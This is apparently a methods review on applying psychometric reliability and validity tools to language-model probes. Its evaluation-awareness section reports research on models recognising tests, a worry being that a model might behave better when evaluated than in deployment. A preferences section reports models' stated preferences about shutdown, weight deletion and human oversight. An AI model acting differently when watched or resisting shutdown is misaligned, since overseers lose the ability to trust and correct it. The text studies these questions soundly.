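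Schools often use two versions of an exam with different questions. Psychologists call these *alternate forms* and have methods for checking whether both measure the same ability. Two item sets with no texts in common are similar to alternate forms.

If the same respondents take both forms, the researcher can fit a model with one factor for each form and estimate the correlation between the factors. A correlation of 1 means that the forms rank respondents identically once measurement error is removed. To test for this, the researcher compares a model that fixes the correlation at 1 with one that estimates it. The estimate corrects for noise as the corrected cosine does, so total scores that correlate at 0.60, with reliabilities of 0.70 and 0.80, imply a factor correlation of about 0.80.

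With models as respondents, the score on an item could be how many standard deviations the statement falls on the correct side of that model's own probe threshold. This avoids comparing coordinates between models. But with 50 independent models, the 95 per cent interval around 0.80 would run from about 0.56 to above 1, even if the reliabilities were known exactly, so the study couldn't rule out that the two sets measure the same thing. With 300 models, the interval would be about 0.70 to 0.90, which would rule that out.

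A high correlation between the factors means that models which separate true from false clearly on one item set also do so on the other. It does not show that a model uses the same direction for both, because larger models may do better on both sets even if the directions each model uses for them are unrelated. Sühr and colleagues raise the same concern about benchmarks, whose scores may correlate because they all reflect model size and the amount of training data.

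To test a claim about one model's directions, the researcher must therefore treat texts as the respondents. The researcher trains several probes on each item set, applies them all to the same collection of texts, and estimates the correlation between the factor behind one group of probes and the factor behind the other. This correlation is a noise-corrected version of the covariance-weighted cosine. It still depends on the texts chosen. Generalizability coefficients address how much of a score's variance comes from texts, wrappers and models.

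When different respondents take two forms of a test, or each form has its own scale, psychologists include *anchor items* that appear in both forms. They use the scores on these items to work out how to convert one scale into the other. For probes, the anchors would be texts that the researcher scores with the probes from both item sets.

The toy example shows how a poor choice of anchors can mislead. Suppose the anchors are the two European statements in Set A. Direction *d*A gives them scores of 4 and 0, and *d*B gives them 13 and 9, so adding 9 to a *d*A score converts it to a *d*B score. For the Asian statements, the same rule predicts 13 and 9, but the actual *d*B scores are 7 and 3. The conversion is wrong by 6 points, which the European anchors could not have revealed. Adding one true and one false Asian statement to the anchors would have revealed the difference.

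## Separating the model's share of a score from that of prompts and items

Many probing studies give each model one score and then compare the models, for example to see whether larger ones are better at recognising tests. The score also depends on the wrapper, items and layer rule the researcher chose. The comparison is trustworthy only if other reasonable choices would give roughly the same ranking. Researchers can use generalizability theory to estimate how similar the rankings would be and which choices affect them most.

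### Dividing a score into components

Cronbach, Gleser and colleagues (1972) set out the theory for tests of people in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*. The *object of measurement* is whatever the researcher wants to tell apart, such as models. The *facets* are features of the measuring procedure that could have been different, such as wrappers and items. The same thing can be either one, depending on the research question. In *Generalizability of High Frequency Oscillation Evaluations in the Ripple Band*, reviewers looked for a certain kind of activity in segments of brain recordings. The segments are the object of measurement if the researcher wants to know which ones contain the activity, but the reviewers are the object if the researcher wants to know how strict each reviewer is.

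Suppose a researcher scores every model with every wrapper on every block of items. Each score is then a sum:

score = average + model + wrapper + item block + model × wrapper + model × item block + wrapper × item block + residual

Every term after the average has its own variance, called a *variance component*, and the components add up to the total variance of a single score.

Interactions with the model are the components that distort a comparison between models. A wrapper that raises every model's AUROC by 0.10 adds to the wrapper component but leaves the ranking unchanged. If it instead raises one model from 0.70 to 0.80 and lowers another from 0.75 to 0.65, it adds to the model-by-wrapper component and reverses their order.

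Researchers estimate the components by analysis of variance. With models crossed with *k* wrappers and nothing else, the model component is

σ²(model) = (*MS*(model) − *MS*(residual)) / *k*

where *MS*(model) is *k* times the variance of the models' average scores, and *MS*(residual) is the mean square left after removing the model and wrapper averages. The subtraction is necessary because averages over a few wrappers would differ somewhat even if the models did not. It can give a negative number, which researchers usually replace with zero. With four models, the estimate has only three degrees of freedom and is very imprecise.

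Two coefficients summarise the result. The *generalizability coefficient*, Eρ², is the model component divided by the sum of that component and the error that affects rankings, which comes from the residual and the interactions involving the model. The *index of dependability*, Φ, also counts the wrapper, item and wrapper-by-item components as error, and applies to claims about a level, such as "this model scores above 0.7". In a training example from NCME's *Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025), the variance between the people tested is 0.25, and the error is 0.09 for rankings and 0.12 for levels. Eρ² is therefore 0.25 / 0.34, or 0.74, and Φ is 0.25 / 0.37, or 0.68.

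### Deciding what to sample more of

A *decision study* uses the estimated components to predict how reliable other designs would be. If the researcher averages each model's score over *k* wrappers and *n* item blocks,

Eρ² = σ²(m) / (σ²(m) + σ²(mw)/*k* + σ²(mi)/*n* + σ²(res)/*kn*)

where m stands for model, w for wrapper and i for item block. Take invented components of 4 for the model, 12 for model by wrapper, 1 for model by item block and 3 for the residual.

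| Wrappers | Item blocks | Calculation | Eρ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 / (4 + 12 + 1 + 3) | 0.20 |
| 1 | 12 | 4 / (4 + 12 + 0.08 + 0.25) | 0.24 |
| 1 | unlimited | 4 / (4 + 12) | 0.25 |
| 12 | 1 | 4 / (4 + 1 + 1 + 0.25) | 0.64 |
| unlimited | 1 | 4 / (4 + 1) | 0.80 |

Running twelve wrappers on one item block gives a coefficient of 0.64, while running one wrapper on twelve blocks takes the same number of runs and gives only 0.24. Once there are many wrappers, however, the items limit the coefficient. With four item blocks, 17 wrappers are enough to reach 0.80, but with one block no number of wrappers is enough.

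*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that a researcher using language models rather than human raters can divide a single compute budget among items, prompt variants and repeats. It recommends a small pilot study to find out where the variance lies, but warns that the result depends on which prompts the pilot includes. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), which analyses models' outputs, argues that three prompting strategies and their interactions with the model contribute little variance compared with other sources.

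### The dispute over evaluation awareness and model size

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Safety researchers worry that a model that recognises a test could behave better there than in ordinary use. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked for it in the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Their preferred probe came from pairs such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?" followed by answer A or answer B. The probe's direction was the difference between the mean activations for the two answers. They tested it on part of the Situational Awareness Dataset, which labels 400 prompts as coming from testing or deployment. Probes trained on six different sets had AUROCs from 0.642 to 0.829 on the same model, so the training items affected the score.

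Two later studies applied this method to models of different sizes and disagreed about the trend. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, reported that the signal grows with size according to a power law. They report 15 models but name only ten outside the Qwen family, which they excluded from the main analysis because they suspected contamination. Qwen was also the family in which the signal did not grow with size, so excluding it favoured their conclusion. The wrapper can also affect the score. In their appendix, replacing GPT-OSS-20B's default chat template with either of two others substantially lowered the best AUROC.

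In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) tested 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5. The best AUROC in Qwen 2.5 rose from 0.711 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.792 at 3 billion, fell to 0.690 at 7 billion, and partly recovered in larger models. In Gemma 2, it fell from 0.756 in the smallest model to 0.586 in the largest. Across all 11 models, the correlation between the best AUROC and the logarithm of model size is about −0.55. Manek also reported that the best layer moves from the end of the network in small models to the beginning in large ones.

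### Thirty-six wrappers on the same text

In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) tested whether the choice of prompt could produce such a disagreement. Noël wrote six framings that describe an evaluation and six that describe ordinary deployment, and combined them into 36 pairs, called wrappers. Every wrapper surrounded the same task texts, and its direction was the difference of means between its two framings. As in the scaling studies, Noël tested each direction on the 400 labelled prompts and scored it by the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5 across all layers, so a score of 0.2 means an AUROC of 0.7 or 0.3.

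The main analysis covers four sizes of Qwen2.5. The table shows three wrappers that share one evaluation framing, in which an oversight team monitors the model during a trial.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a user's task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | 0.94 |
| Model behind a production service | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
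| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

The correlation ranged from −0.988 to +0.939 across the 36 wrappers. It was positive for 21 and negative for 15. A researcher who used only one wrapper could have concluded that evaluation awareness increases, decreases or stays level as models get larger.

A correlation across only four models can easily be strong by chance, so Noël checked whether each wrapper's slope was reproducible. The slopes from one half of the scoring items correlated at 0.78 with those from the other half, or 0.87 after the Spearman–Brown correction. The choice of scoring items therefore doesn't explain the differences between wrappers. But both halves used the same four models, so the check can't show that a wrapper would give the same slope with other models of those sizes.

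The directions also depended on the wrapper. In ten models from four families, two directions from the same wrapper but different halves of the items had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different wrappers had an average cosine of 0.37. Correcting for noise would barely change the 0.37, because the directions are so consistent within a wrapper. Noël attributes 27.3 per cent of the variance in the directions to a part common to all wrappers, 39.9 per cent to the evaluation framing and 31.5 per cent to the deployment framing. On these figures, two wrappers with different framings would have a cosine of about 0.27. The average is higher because two-sevenths of the pairs of wrappers share a framing.

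The near-perfect agreement across items arises partly because the same task text appears under both framings, so most of its effect cancels out. A single item already gives a direction with a cosine of 0.99 to the full one. Manek's training questions vary in wording, and directions from single questions had a cosine of only 0.138 to the full one. Using half the set raised this to 0.931. A design whose items vary this much needs many of them, regardless of how many wrappers it uses.

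### How much of the score belongs to the model

In the main design, differences between the four models accounted for 0.8 per cent of the variance in the score. With one wrapper and one set of scoring items, the generalizability coefficient was 0.018 and Φ was 0.014. The model-by-wrapper variance component was 13.4 times the model-by-item component, so unlimited items would raise the generalizability coefficient only to 0.021, while unlimited wrappers would raise it to 0.541. The smallest model scored highest with 11 wrappers, and the largest model scored highest with 14.

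The 36 wrappers are less informative than 36 independent ones because each framing appears in six of them. If one evaluation framing favours the 7B model, it does so in all six wrappers that use it, and adding deployment framings doesn't average the effect away. Treating the wrappers as independent gives a coefficient of 0.629 for the full design, but accounting for the 6 × 6 structure lowers it to 0.257.

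Details that papers usually omit had an even larger effect. To reproduce a published score, Noël had to decide which layers to search, whether to drop blank tokens and the start-of-text token before averaging, whether to truncate long prompts, and how to encode line breaks. Noël wrote 12 versions of the procedure that fit the published descriptions and added them to the design as another facet. The choice of version accounted for 27.5 per cent of the variance, more than any other component. The coefficient was 0.526 with the version held fixed and 0.041 for claims meant to hold across versions. Because Noël wrote all the versions, these figures don't show how much code varies between research groups, but a few lines of documentation would remove most of the uncertainty.

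Noël suggests that about nine wrappers would be enough for a coefficient of 0.80, but nine is better read as a minimum because it assumes that the models differ as much as their published scores do. The four published scores cover a range of 0.102, but they include the wrapper effects that Noël wants to remove. After averaging over the 36 wrappers, the range was 0.023. With the model variance that Noël measured in Qwen2.5, no number of wrappers reaches 0.80 with the existing items. A calculation that treats the two kinds of framing separately calls for 56 evaluation framings.

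### Surface cues and the score expected by chance

Even with enough wrappers, the scoring prompts would be a problem because the testing prompts are artificial multiple-choice questions about AI, while the deployment prompts are requests from real users. A classifier that used only the counts of 725 words separated them with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" and "would" indicated testing, and "write" and "message" indicated deployment. Nguyen and colleagues had compared their probe with classifiers based on prompt length and on special characters, which reached only 0.584 and 0.598, so their checks did not detect this difference in vocabulary.

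The word-count classifier had an advantage over the probes because it learned from the scoring labels, so a probe does not have to beat its score of 0.993. But that score does mean that any direction related to prompt format will separate the two classes to some extent. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by varying format and evaluation context separately. Its probes mostly tracked format and failed when the prompts changed format.

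Noël then estimated the chance score for the published probes by randomly reversing the signs of the pairs' differences, as *SteerCheck* does, and taking the best layer as usual. Noël did this 200 times for each of four Qwen2.5 models, with two prompt formats that both appear in Manek's released code. The average scores from these scrambled directions were 70 to 116 per cent of the published scores.

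The 0.5B model's published score of 0.211 was 2.07 standard deviations above the scrambled average under one format (0.148) but only 0.18 standard deviations above it under the other (0.206). No other model scored more than two standard deviations above the scrambled average under the first format, but two others did under the second. The 7B model's published score, 0.190, was below the scrambled average under both formats.

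This comparison is somewhat too strict because the scrambled directions keep some of the original signal. Given the split-half cosine of 0.931 for these 204 pairs, a scrambled direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.3 with the real one, positive or negative, and the score ignores the sign. The remaining signal probably isn't the main reason the scrambled directions scored so high, because random directions that didn't come from the pairs scored about as high. The result still supports the limited conclusion that the published scores for these four models are too close to chance to rank them.

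### Which of the published claims survives

Noël reanalysed one claim from each scaling study. Searching all the layers inflates each model's score. After Noël subtracted this inflation, Chaudhary and colleagues' correlation between score and model size fell only from 0.600 to 0.561. The correction was about 30 per cent of the typical score, but nearly the same for small and large models.

Noël therefore counts the claim as surviving, but the test was mild. Scrambling the training pairs would have required running all 15 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. The reanalysis also kept the original wrapper and still excluded Qwen. Even if the 15 models were independent, the 95 per cent interval around 0.561 would run from about 0.07 to 0.83.

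Manek's claim about depth is no longer supported. When Noël resampled the items, the best layer moved across 26 per cent of the network in the median model and 83 per cent in the least stable one, because many layers score almost equally well. A shift from the last layers to the first is larger than the typical movement, so the claim could still be true. To test it, researchers would need to report how often each layer scores best, not just which layer is best overall.

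Noël attributes the disagreement over the trend to the wrappers, because the same design can produce both positive and negative correlations. This shows only that the wrappers could have caused it, since a range from −0.988 to +0.939 would include nearly any published correlation. Both studies built their probes from the same question pairs, which Nguyen and colleagues had written, but they tested different models and perhaps formatted the prompts differently. Either difference could explain the opposite trends, and Noël acknowledges that the slopes were never directly comparable.

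The exclusion of Qwen raises a similar question. Contamination is a property of the model, so if it explained the small Qwen models' high scores, those scores should be high under every wrapper. But the small models outscored the large ones under exactly half of Noël's wrappers. Noël concludes that the pattern alone doesn't establish contamination, but doesn't claim to have ruled it out.

The layer and item axes also appear to be swapped in two of the released score files. Using the files unchanged reproduces a published result, but correcting the axes reverses the sign of the relationship with size. Noël doesn't identify the study and says both groups of authors have been contacted. Neither appears to have published a reply by October 2026.

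### How far Noël's figures generalise

Noël's study is a single-author preprint, and its main coefficients come from four models in one family. Noël also wrote the framings instead of sampling them from published studies, so a less varied collection might have produced a smaller wrapper effect. Noël repeated the analysis on Qwen3 and OLMo-2 to check how far the results extend. The Qwen2.5 figures below come from a slightly different calculation that makes them comparable with the other two.

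| Models | Sizes | Wrappers with a positive correlation | Model's share of variance | Eρ² | Model-by-wrapper ÷ model-by-item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | 58% | 0.8% | 0.012 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3 | 6 | 67% | 3.2% | 0.067 | 7.7 |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | 83% | 13.1% | 0.263 | 2.1 |

In all three families, changing the wrapper could reverse the trend in score with model size, and the model-by-wrapper component was larger than the model component. The severity of the problem varied by family. In OLMo-2, the score rose with model size under 30 of the 36 wrappers, so the sign of the trend is fairly predictable there. The 0.8 per cent figure is for Qwen2.5 and should not be generalised to all language models.

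Coefficients from so few models can also change drastically with the sample. For comparisons across families with a single wrapper, Noël obtained 0.00002 with seven models from three families and 0.640 after adding three small SmolLM2 models. Noël rejects the higher value because all the models in the added family are small, which confounds family with size. Noël gives no interval for the main coefficients, but such intervals can be wide. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared the safety scores of five models across four benchmarks and four *scaffolds* (the software setups around a model) and obtained a coefficient of 0.251, with a 95 per cent interval from 0 to 0.879. Tripling the benchmarks and doubling the scaffolds would raise the estimate only to 0.51.

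Studies differ in how many prompt sets they use. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, measured six models with a single set of 16 prompt pairs and cited the scaling result of Chaudhary and colleagues as motivation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) compares ten probes, including directions from a set of 16 pairs, a subset of four and two single pairs. It also chooses each probe's layer using the base model before testing the model of interest. Reporting several probes shows readers how much the result depends on the prompts, though four overlapping sets of pairs are too few to estimate a variance component.

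### The same analysis of stated preferences

*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) applies generalizability theory to models' stated preferences. The study concerns outputs, so it provides no evidence about activations, but the problem is similar. AI welfare researchers have reported conflicting results about models' preferences, and they used different questions, models and methods.

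Hung measured eight models' preferences over 15 outcomes, such as shutdown, repetitive work and human oversight, using five *instruments*, or question formats, and ran each one five times. In one instrument, the model chose between two outcomes, and in another it predicted the choice. Two others raised the intensity of an outcome until the model gave up points to avoid it. In the last, the model was asked for an exchange rate between outcomes. Three models, including Claude, gave too many unusable answers, so the variance analysis covers the other five.

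The analysis measures each model's profile across the outcomes, meaning which ones it prefers more than other models do. The part of the profile that changed with the instrument had a variance of 0.196, compared with 0.028 for the part that was the same for every instrument, so it made up 87.6 per cent of the two combined. In simulated data where every instrument measured the same preferences, this share averaged 27.8 per cent, with a 95th percentile of 36.5 per cent, so unequal noise in the instruments can't explain the result. The share stayed between 78 and 93 per cent when Hung removed any one model or instrument.

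With a residual variance of 0.328, the coefficient for five instruments and five repeats is

0.028 / (0.028 + 0.196/5 + 0.328/25) = 0.35

The coefficient is 0.05 for one instrument used once. Doubling the repeats from five to ten raises it to 0.38, while doubling the instruments from five to ten raises it to 0.52. Reaching 0.80 with five repeats would take about 38 instruments. That projection assumes the instruments are a random sample of possible ones, but the five were not independent. Averaged over all the models, the choices and predicted choices ranked the outcomes almost identically (correlation 0.99), and the two intensity instruments correlated at 0.86. The choices correlated with the intensity instruments at only 0.01 and −0.29. Adding more instruments of a familiar type may therefore increase agreement without showing whether it extends to other types.

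The overall coefficient also obscures large differences between outcomes. When Hung analysed each outcome separately, the coefficient for human oversight was 0.894, so the instruments largely agreed on which models were more willing to accept it. The estimated model component was zero for weight deletion, reduced computing power, leaving a distressing conversation and keeping memories between conversations. The models may still differ on these four outcomes, but five instruments and five models were too few to detect a difference.

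## Testing whether the structure is the construct it is named after

A direction can be reliable, transfer between item sets and respond the same way under every wrapper, and still be named after the wrong construct. Suppose the moral sentences in every item set are more upsetting than the neutral ones. A direction that responds to upsetting content would then pass all the earlier tests as a "moral" direction, and collecting more sets of the same kind would only add support for the wrong name. Reblitz-Richardson's six moral directions could be mislabeled in this way.

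### A network of predicted relations

Psychologists faced this problem with properties such as anxiety, which have no perfect measure to check a test against. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed checking what theory predicts about the construct instead. They called the construct's predicted relations to other constructs and to observable behaviour a *nomological network*. Each prediction that holds supports the test, while a failed prediction may mean that the test, the theory or the experiment is wrong.

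For a truth direction, the network might include these predictions:

- Negating a true statement lowers its score.
- Paraphrasing a statement leaves its score unchanged.
- A false statement doesn't score higher just because its wording is common.
- A claim scores higher after a premise that supports it, but not after an irrelevant one.
- Moving the activations along the direction changes what the model treats as true.

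Most probing studies test few predictions of this kind. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of probing classifiers calls the usual network of predictions "extremely thin". Decodability holds by construction, good papers partly test one or two further predictions, and about four typically remain untested. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) is an exception. It tests whether a premise changes the truth score of a hypothesis, and whether moving the premise's activation along the truth direction changes the probability the model assigns to the hypothesis. The probes responded to context, including context that should have made no difference.

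Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske (1959) distinguished *convergent* evidence, which shows that different measures of one construct agree, from *discriminant* evidence, which shows that a measure doesn't simply reflect some other construct. For example, *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its grammaticality probe's scores correlate only weakly with sentence probability, which is discriminant evidence.

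Samuel Messick (1995) described how a score can miss part of the construct or include something irrelevant to it. A truth probe that works only on geography has the first fault, and direction *d*B, which also responds to the continent, has the second. Messick treated validity as a judgement about how people interpret a score, based on several kinds of evidence, so no single coefficient can establish it.

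### Two constructs in two formats

Campbell and Fiske combined both kinds of evidence in a *multitrait-multimethod table*, which covers at least two constructs, each measured by at least two methods. A researcher could use one to test whether a probe for moral wrongness measures unpleasantness instead.

The researcher describes 200 events, each in a single sentence and in a short story. Some events are wrong and unpleasant, such as robbing a hospital patient. Others are unpleasant but not wrong, such as a pet dying of old age. The rest are wrong but pleasant to read about, such as a cheerful holiday paid for with a friend's stolen card. For each format, the researcher trains a wrongness probe and an unpleasantness probe on other events, then uses them to score all 200.

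In this invented example, the construct accounts for 60 per cent of the variance in each score. Another 20 per cent comes from features of the particular text, such as its length, that affect both probes used on that format. The remaining 20 per cent is noise. Across the events, wrongness and unpleasantness correlate at 0.3. The table shows the correlations between the scores, with reliabilities in brackets.

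| | Wrongness, sentence | Wrongness, story | Unpleasantness, sentence | Unpleasantness, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness, sentence | (0.80) | | | |
| Wrongness, story | 0.60 | (0.80) | | |
| Unpleasantness, sentence | 0.38 | 0.18 | (0.80) | |
| Unpleasantness, story | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.60 | (0.80) |

The two wrongness scores correlate at 0.60, which is convergent evidence. Wrongness and unpleasantness correlate at 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 across formats, and at 0.18 + 0.20 = 0.38 within a format, where both scores also reflect features of the same text. The probes pass because 0.60 exceeds both values.

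Suppose the probes named "wrongness" respond to unpleasantness instead. The two wrongness scores still correlate at 0.60, so a researcher who checked only agreement between formats would miss the problem. But the correlation between "wrongness" and unpleasantness rises from 0.18 to 0.60 across formats and from 0.38 to 0.80 within a format. Because 0.80 equals the reliability, the two probes for each format rank the events identically apart from noise.

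The test works only because some of the events are wrong but not unpleasant, or unpleasant but not wrong. If every wrong event were unpleasant and every other event pleasant, a good wrongness probe and a mislabelled one would produce the same table. A probe that mixes the two constructs is harder to recognise than one that measures only unpleasantness. Its correlation with unpleasantness would lie between those of the other two probes, and interpreting that value requires knowing how strongly wrongness and unpleasantness correlate across the events. Varying unpleasantness while keeping wrongness fixed avoids this problem.

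### Editing only the nuisance

*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) begins with two scores that have the same AUROC. The target *T* and a nuisance variable *N* are each either 0 or 1. One score is *T* and the other is *T* + α*N*, with α between 0 and 1. The second score is at least 1 for every positive item and at most α for every negative item, so both scores have an AUROC of 1. But changing *N* alone changes the second score by α.

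Noise lowers the AUROC of the mixed score, but only slightly if *T* and *N* usually agree. Suppose α is 0.8, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, and *N* matches *T* in 90 per cent of items. A positive item without the nuisance scores on average only 0.2 higher than a negative item with it, so the AUROC for such pairs is 0.76. But these are only 1 per cent of positive–negative pairs, so the overall AUROC is still 0.998.

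Klein therefore measured *nuisance sensitivity*. This is the average change in score when an edit flips only the nuisance, divided by the difference between the two classes' average scores on items where target and nuisance are unrelated. A value of 0 means no net change, and 1 means the edit changes the score as much as a change of class would. In Set A of the toy example, changing the continent changes the score of *d*B by 6 and the classes differ by 4, so the sensitivity of *d*B is 6/4 = 1.5.

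The study covered four combinations of target and nuisance:

- *Service and food.* The target is a restaurant reviewer's opinion of the service, and the nuisance is their opinion of the food. People had rewritten the reviews to change one opinion and leave the other alone.
- *Occupation and gender.* The target is whether a biography describes a surgeon or a nurse. A language model changed the person's first name, pronouns and other gendered words.
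- *Sentiment and negation.* The target is whether a product review is negative. The language model added or removed negations, for instance by changing "doesn't work" to "fails".
- *Sentiment and first person.* The target is the same, but the model added or removed references to the writer, as in changing "Would recommend" to "I would recommend".

Two language models judged every edit, and Klein kept only those that both accepted. For comparison, placebo edits replaced neutral words with synonyms.

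For each combination, Klein trained 70 standard probes on each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, using 2,000 texts for each probe. The probes covered seven layers and used differences of means, logistic regression and partial least squares, which combines several components related to the label. In the training data for the results below, the nuisance matched the target 90 per cent of the time. Probes are "equivalent" if their AUROC was statistically within 0.01 of the best. Values for Qwen come before the slash and values for Gemma after it.

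| Target and nuisance | Edits kept | Best AUROC | Equivalent probes | Their nuisance sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service and food | 86 of 210 | 0.966 / 0.979 | 9 / 8 | 0.54–0.83 / 0.25–0.63 |
| Occupation and gender | 1,451 of 1,561 | 0.998 / 0.998 | 65 / 61 | 0.09–0.42 / 0.11–0.33 |
| Sentiment and negation | 834 of 1,427 | 0.992 / 0.994 | 45 / 60 | 0.03–0.12 / 0.02–0.11 |
| Sentiment and first person | 736 of 1,083 | 0.993 / 0.994 | 27 / 49 | 0.11–0.22 / 0.06–0.25 |

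With the most sensitive of the equivalent service probes, rewriting only the comments about food moved the "service" score 83 per cent of the way to the opposite class, while the median placebo edit moved scores by 0.01 to 0.06.

Probes with higher accuracy weren't reliably less sensitive to the nuisance attribute. Among probes within 0.05 of the best AUROC, the rank correlation between AUROC and nuisance sensitivity ranged from −0.61 (service and food) to +0.38 (occupation and gender), both in Gemma. Convergent evidence didn't separate good probes from bad ones either. Rewriting the comments about service changed the score of every near-best service probe by 0.84 to 1.19 times the gap between classes, but the same probes' sensitivity to food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89 across all the training mixtures.

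### Where the sensitivity comes from

The two sets of product reviews show that the training sample can create the dependence. When Klein made both nuisances match the target 90 per cent of the time, the median sensitivity was 0.12 to 0.17 for first person and 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. One might expect the reverse from ordinary reviews, where negations appear in 64 per cent of negative reviews and 30 per cent of positive ones, while references to the writer are about equally common in both (66 and 68 per cent).

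Training on data where the nuisance was unrelated to the target removed most of the effect. Near-best probes then had sensitivities within 0.08 of zero for occupation and for both product-review nuisances. For service and food in Qwen, sensitivities ranged from 0.02 to 0.28. Changes in opposite directions can also average out to nearly zero. For those service probes, the median net shift was 0.07, but the median absolute change was 0.25.

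Balanced training was less effective for service and food because the model's representations of the two opinions overlap. Their directions had cosines of 0.65 to 0.83. Balancing makes the two opinions unrelated in the training data, but it can't remove the overlap in the model, so a difference of means for service still responds to food.

### Choosing a probe on conflicting items

Editing texts is laborious, so Klein also tested a way to choose a probe without edited texts. It uses only existing items on which target and nuisance disagree, such as reviews that praise the food and criticise the service. A probe that relies on the nuisance ranks these *conflict items* badly, so the method chooses the probe with the highest AUROC on them. This requires nuisance labels for the development data.

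The table compares this rule with the usual practice of choosing the probe with the highest overall AUROC. In the last column, the candidates also include *nuisance-erased* probes. Klein made these by removing the direction that, within each class, separates texts with the nuisance from texts without it, and then fitting a logistic regression. The values are nuisance sensitivities for Qwen and Gemma, averaged over three training samples.

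| Target and nuisance | Highest overall AUROC | Highest AUROC on conflict items | Same rule, with erased probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service and food | 0.69 / 0.41 | 0.54 / 0.26 | 0.34 / 0.11 |
| Occupation and gender | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.03 / 0.02 |
| Sentiment and negation | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Sentiment and first person | 0.17 / 0.10 | 0.11 / 0.08 | 0.07 / 0.04 |

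On average, the conflict rule lowered overall AUROC by at most 0.012, or 0.007 with erased probes included. It helped least for negation, where sensitivity was already low. But a score of −*N*, which contains only the nuisance, ranks conflict items perfectly, so the rule is safe only for probes that already do well on ordinary items.

### What Klein's study leaves uncertain

The widest range of sensitivities has the weakest statistical support. Only nine Qwen probes and eight Gemma probes were equivalent to the best for service and food, and their sensitivities come from 86 edits. The sensitivities also depend on how strictly the judges filtered the edits. For near-best Qwen probes, the range was 0.46 to 0.89 with only the accepted edits and 0.61 to 1.15 with all 210 edits. The ranking of the probes changed little, so the evidence that equally accurate probes differ in sensitivity is stronger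 than the evidence for any particular value.

The quality of the edits is also a concern. The two judges often disagreed (kappa between 0.06 and 0.55). Only the restaurant reviews had human labels. There, 94 per cent of the accepted edits were correct, but the judges had rejected half of the correct edits. For negation, two other language models rated 12 and 22 per cent of a sample of accepted edits as faulty, usually because the edits had changed the strength or content of the opinion. Some of the apparent sensitivity to negation may therefore be a correct response to a changed opinion.

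Klein tested one named nuisance at a time, using linear probes in two models of 7 and 9 billion parameters. A probe that passes could still depend on an untested nuisance. The 90 per cent match between nuisance and target is close to the natural rate for gender and occupation but artificial for first person and sentiment. The edits also show which features of the text affect a score, but not whether the model uses that information to produce its answers.

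### From moral vignettes to a questionnaire

Convergent evidence is stronger when the two measures have little in common besides the construct. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) built directions from one kind of item and tested them on two others. They studied both the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each of five moral foundations, they used a language model to expand published vignettes into about 200 scenarios. They computed each direction as the difference between the average activations for that foundation and for a contrast group, either the other foundations or violations of social norms.

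The directions carry over to natural text, but weakly. Yu and colleagues first applied them to Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation, and measured how far the scores of moral posts were from those of posts in a social-norm baseline, in standard deviations. In the seven base models, this distance ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 and was significant for all 35 combinations of model and foundation. If the scores are normally distributed with equal variance, even 0.71 corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.69. These values are also somewhat raised because Yu and colleagues reported the layer with the largest separation.

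Yu and colleagues conclude that models represent morality as several distinct dimensions, contrary to theories that reduce it to harm. The contrasts between foundations support this less than they seem to. Each foundation's vector is computed by subtracting the average of the other four, so the five vectors sum to zero when the groups are equal in size. If the vectors are also equally long, their average cosine is −0.25, whatever the model represents. Reblitz-Richardson's directions, which were computed by contrast with neutral sentences, had positive cosines with one another. The human labels on the Reddit posts are better evidence, because they were not used to build the directions.

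In a second, causal test, Yu and colleagues added each foundation's direction to the activations while the model answered the MFQ-2, a questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for that foundation rose roughly linearly with the amount added (*R*² of at least 0.90). They had chosen each layer by how well it responded to steering, so this success rate describes only the most responsive layers.

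The success rate also measures only each direction's effect on its own foundation, so a direction that made the model agree with every statement could pass too. Ruling this out requires a 5 × 5 table of every direction's effect on every foundation's score, with the largest entries on the diagonal. Yu and colleagues do report that, outside the moral questionnaire, steering shifted answers about general values and political ideology in the way that human research predicts, including a link between conservatism and the foundations of loyalty, authority and sanctity. Such specific shifts are harder to explain as general agreement.

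The questionnaire may also measure only how a model answers questionnaires. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality with their behaviour on related tasks, such as writing reference letters, recommending neighbourhoods and giving advice. The tests correlated with one another as theory predicts, so they had convergent validity. But none of the scores matched the models' behaviour on the tasks, and for sexism and racism, the correlations between scores and behaviour were negative.

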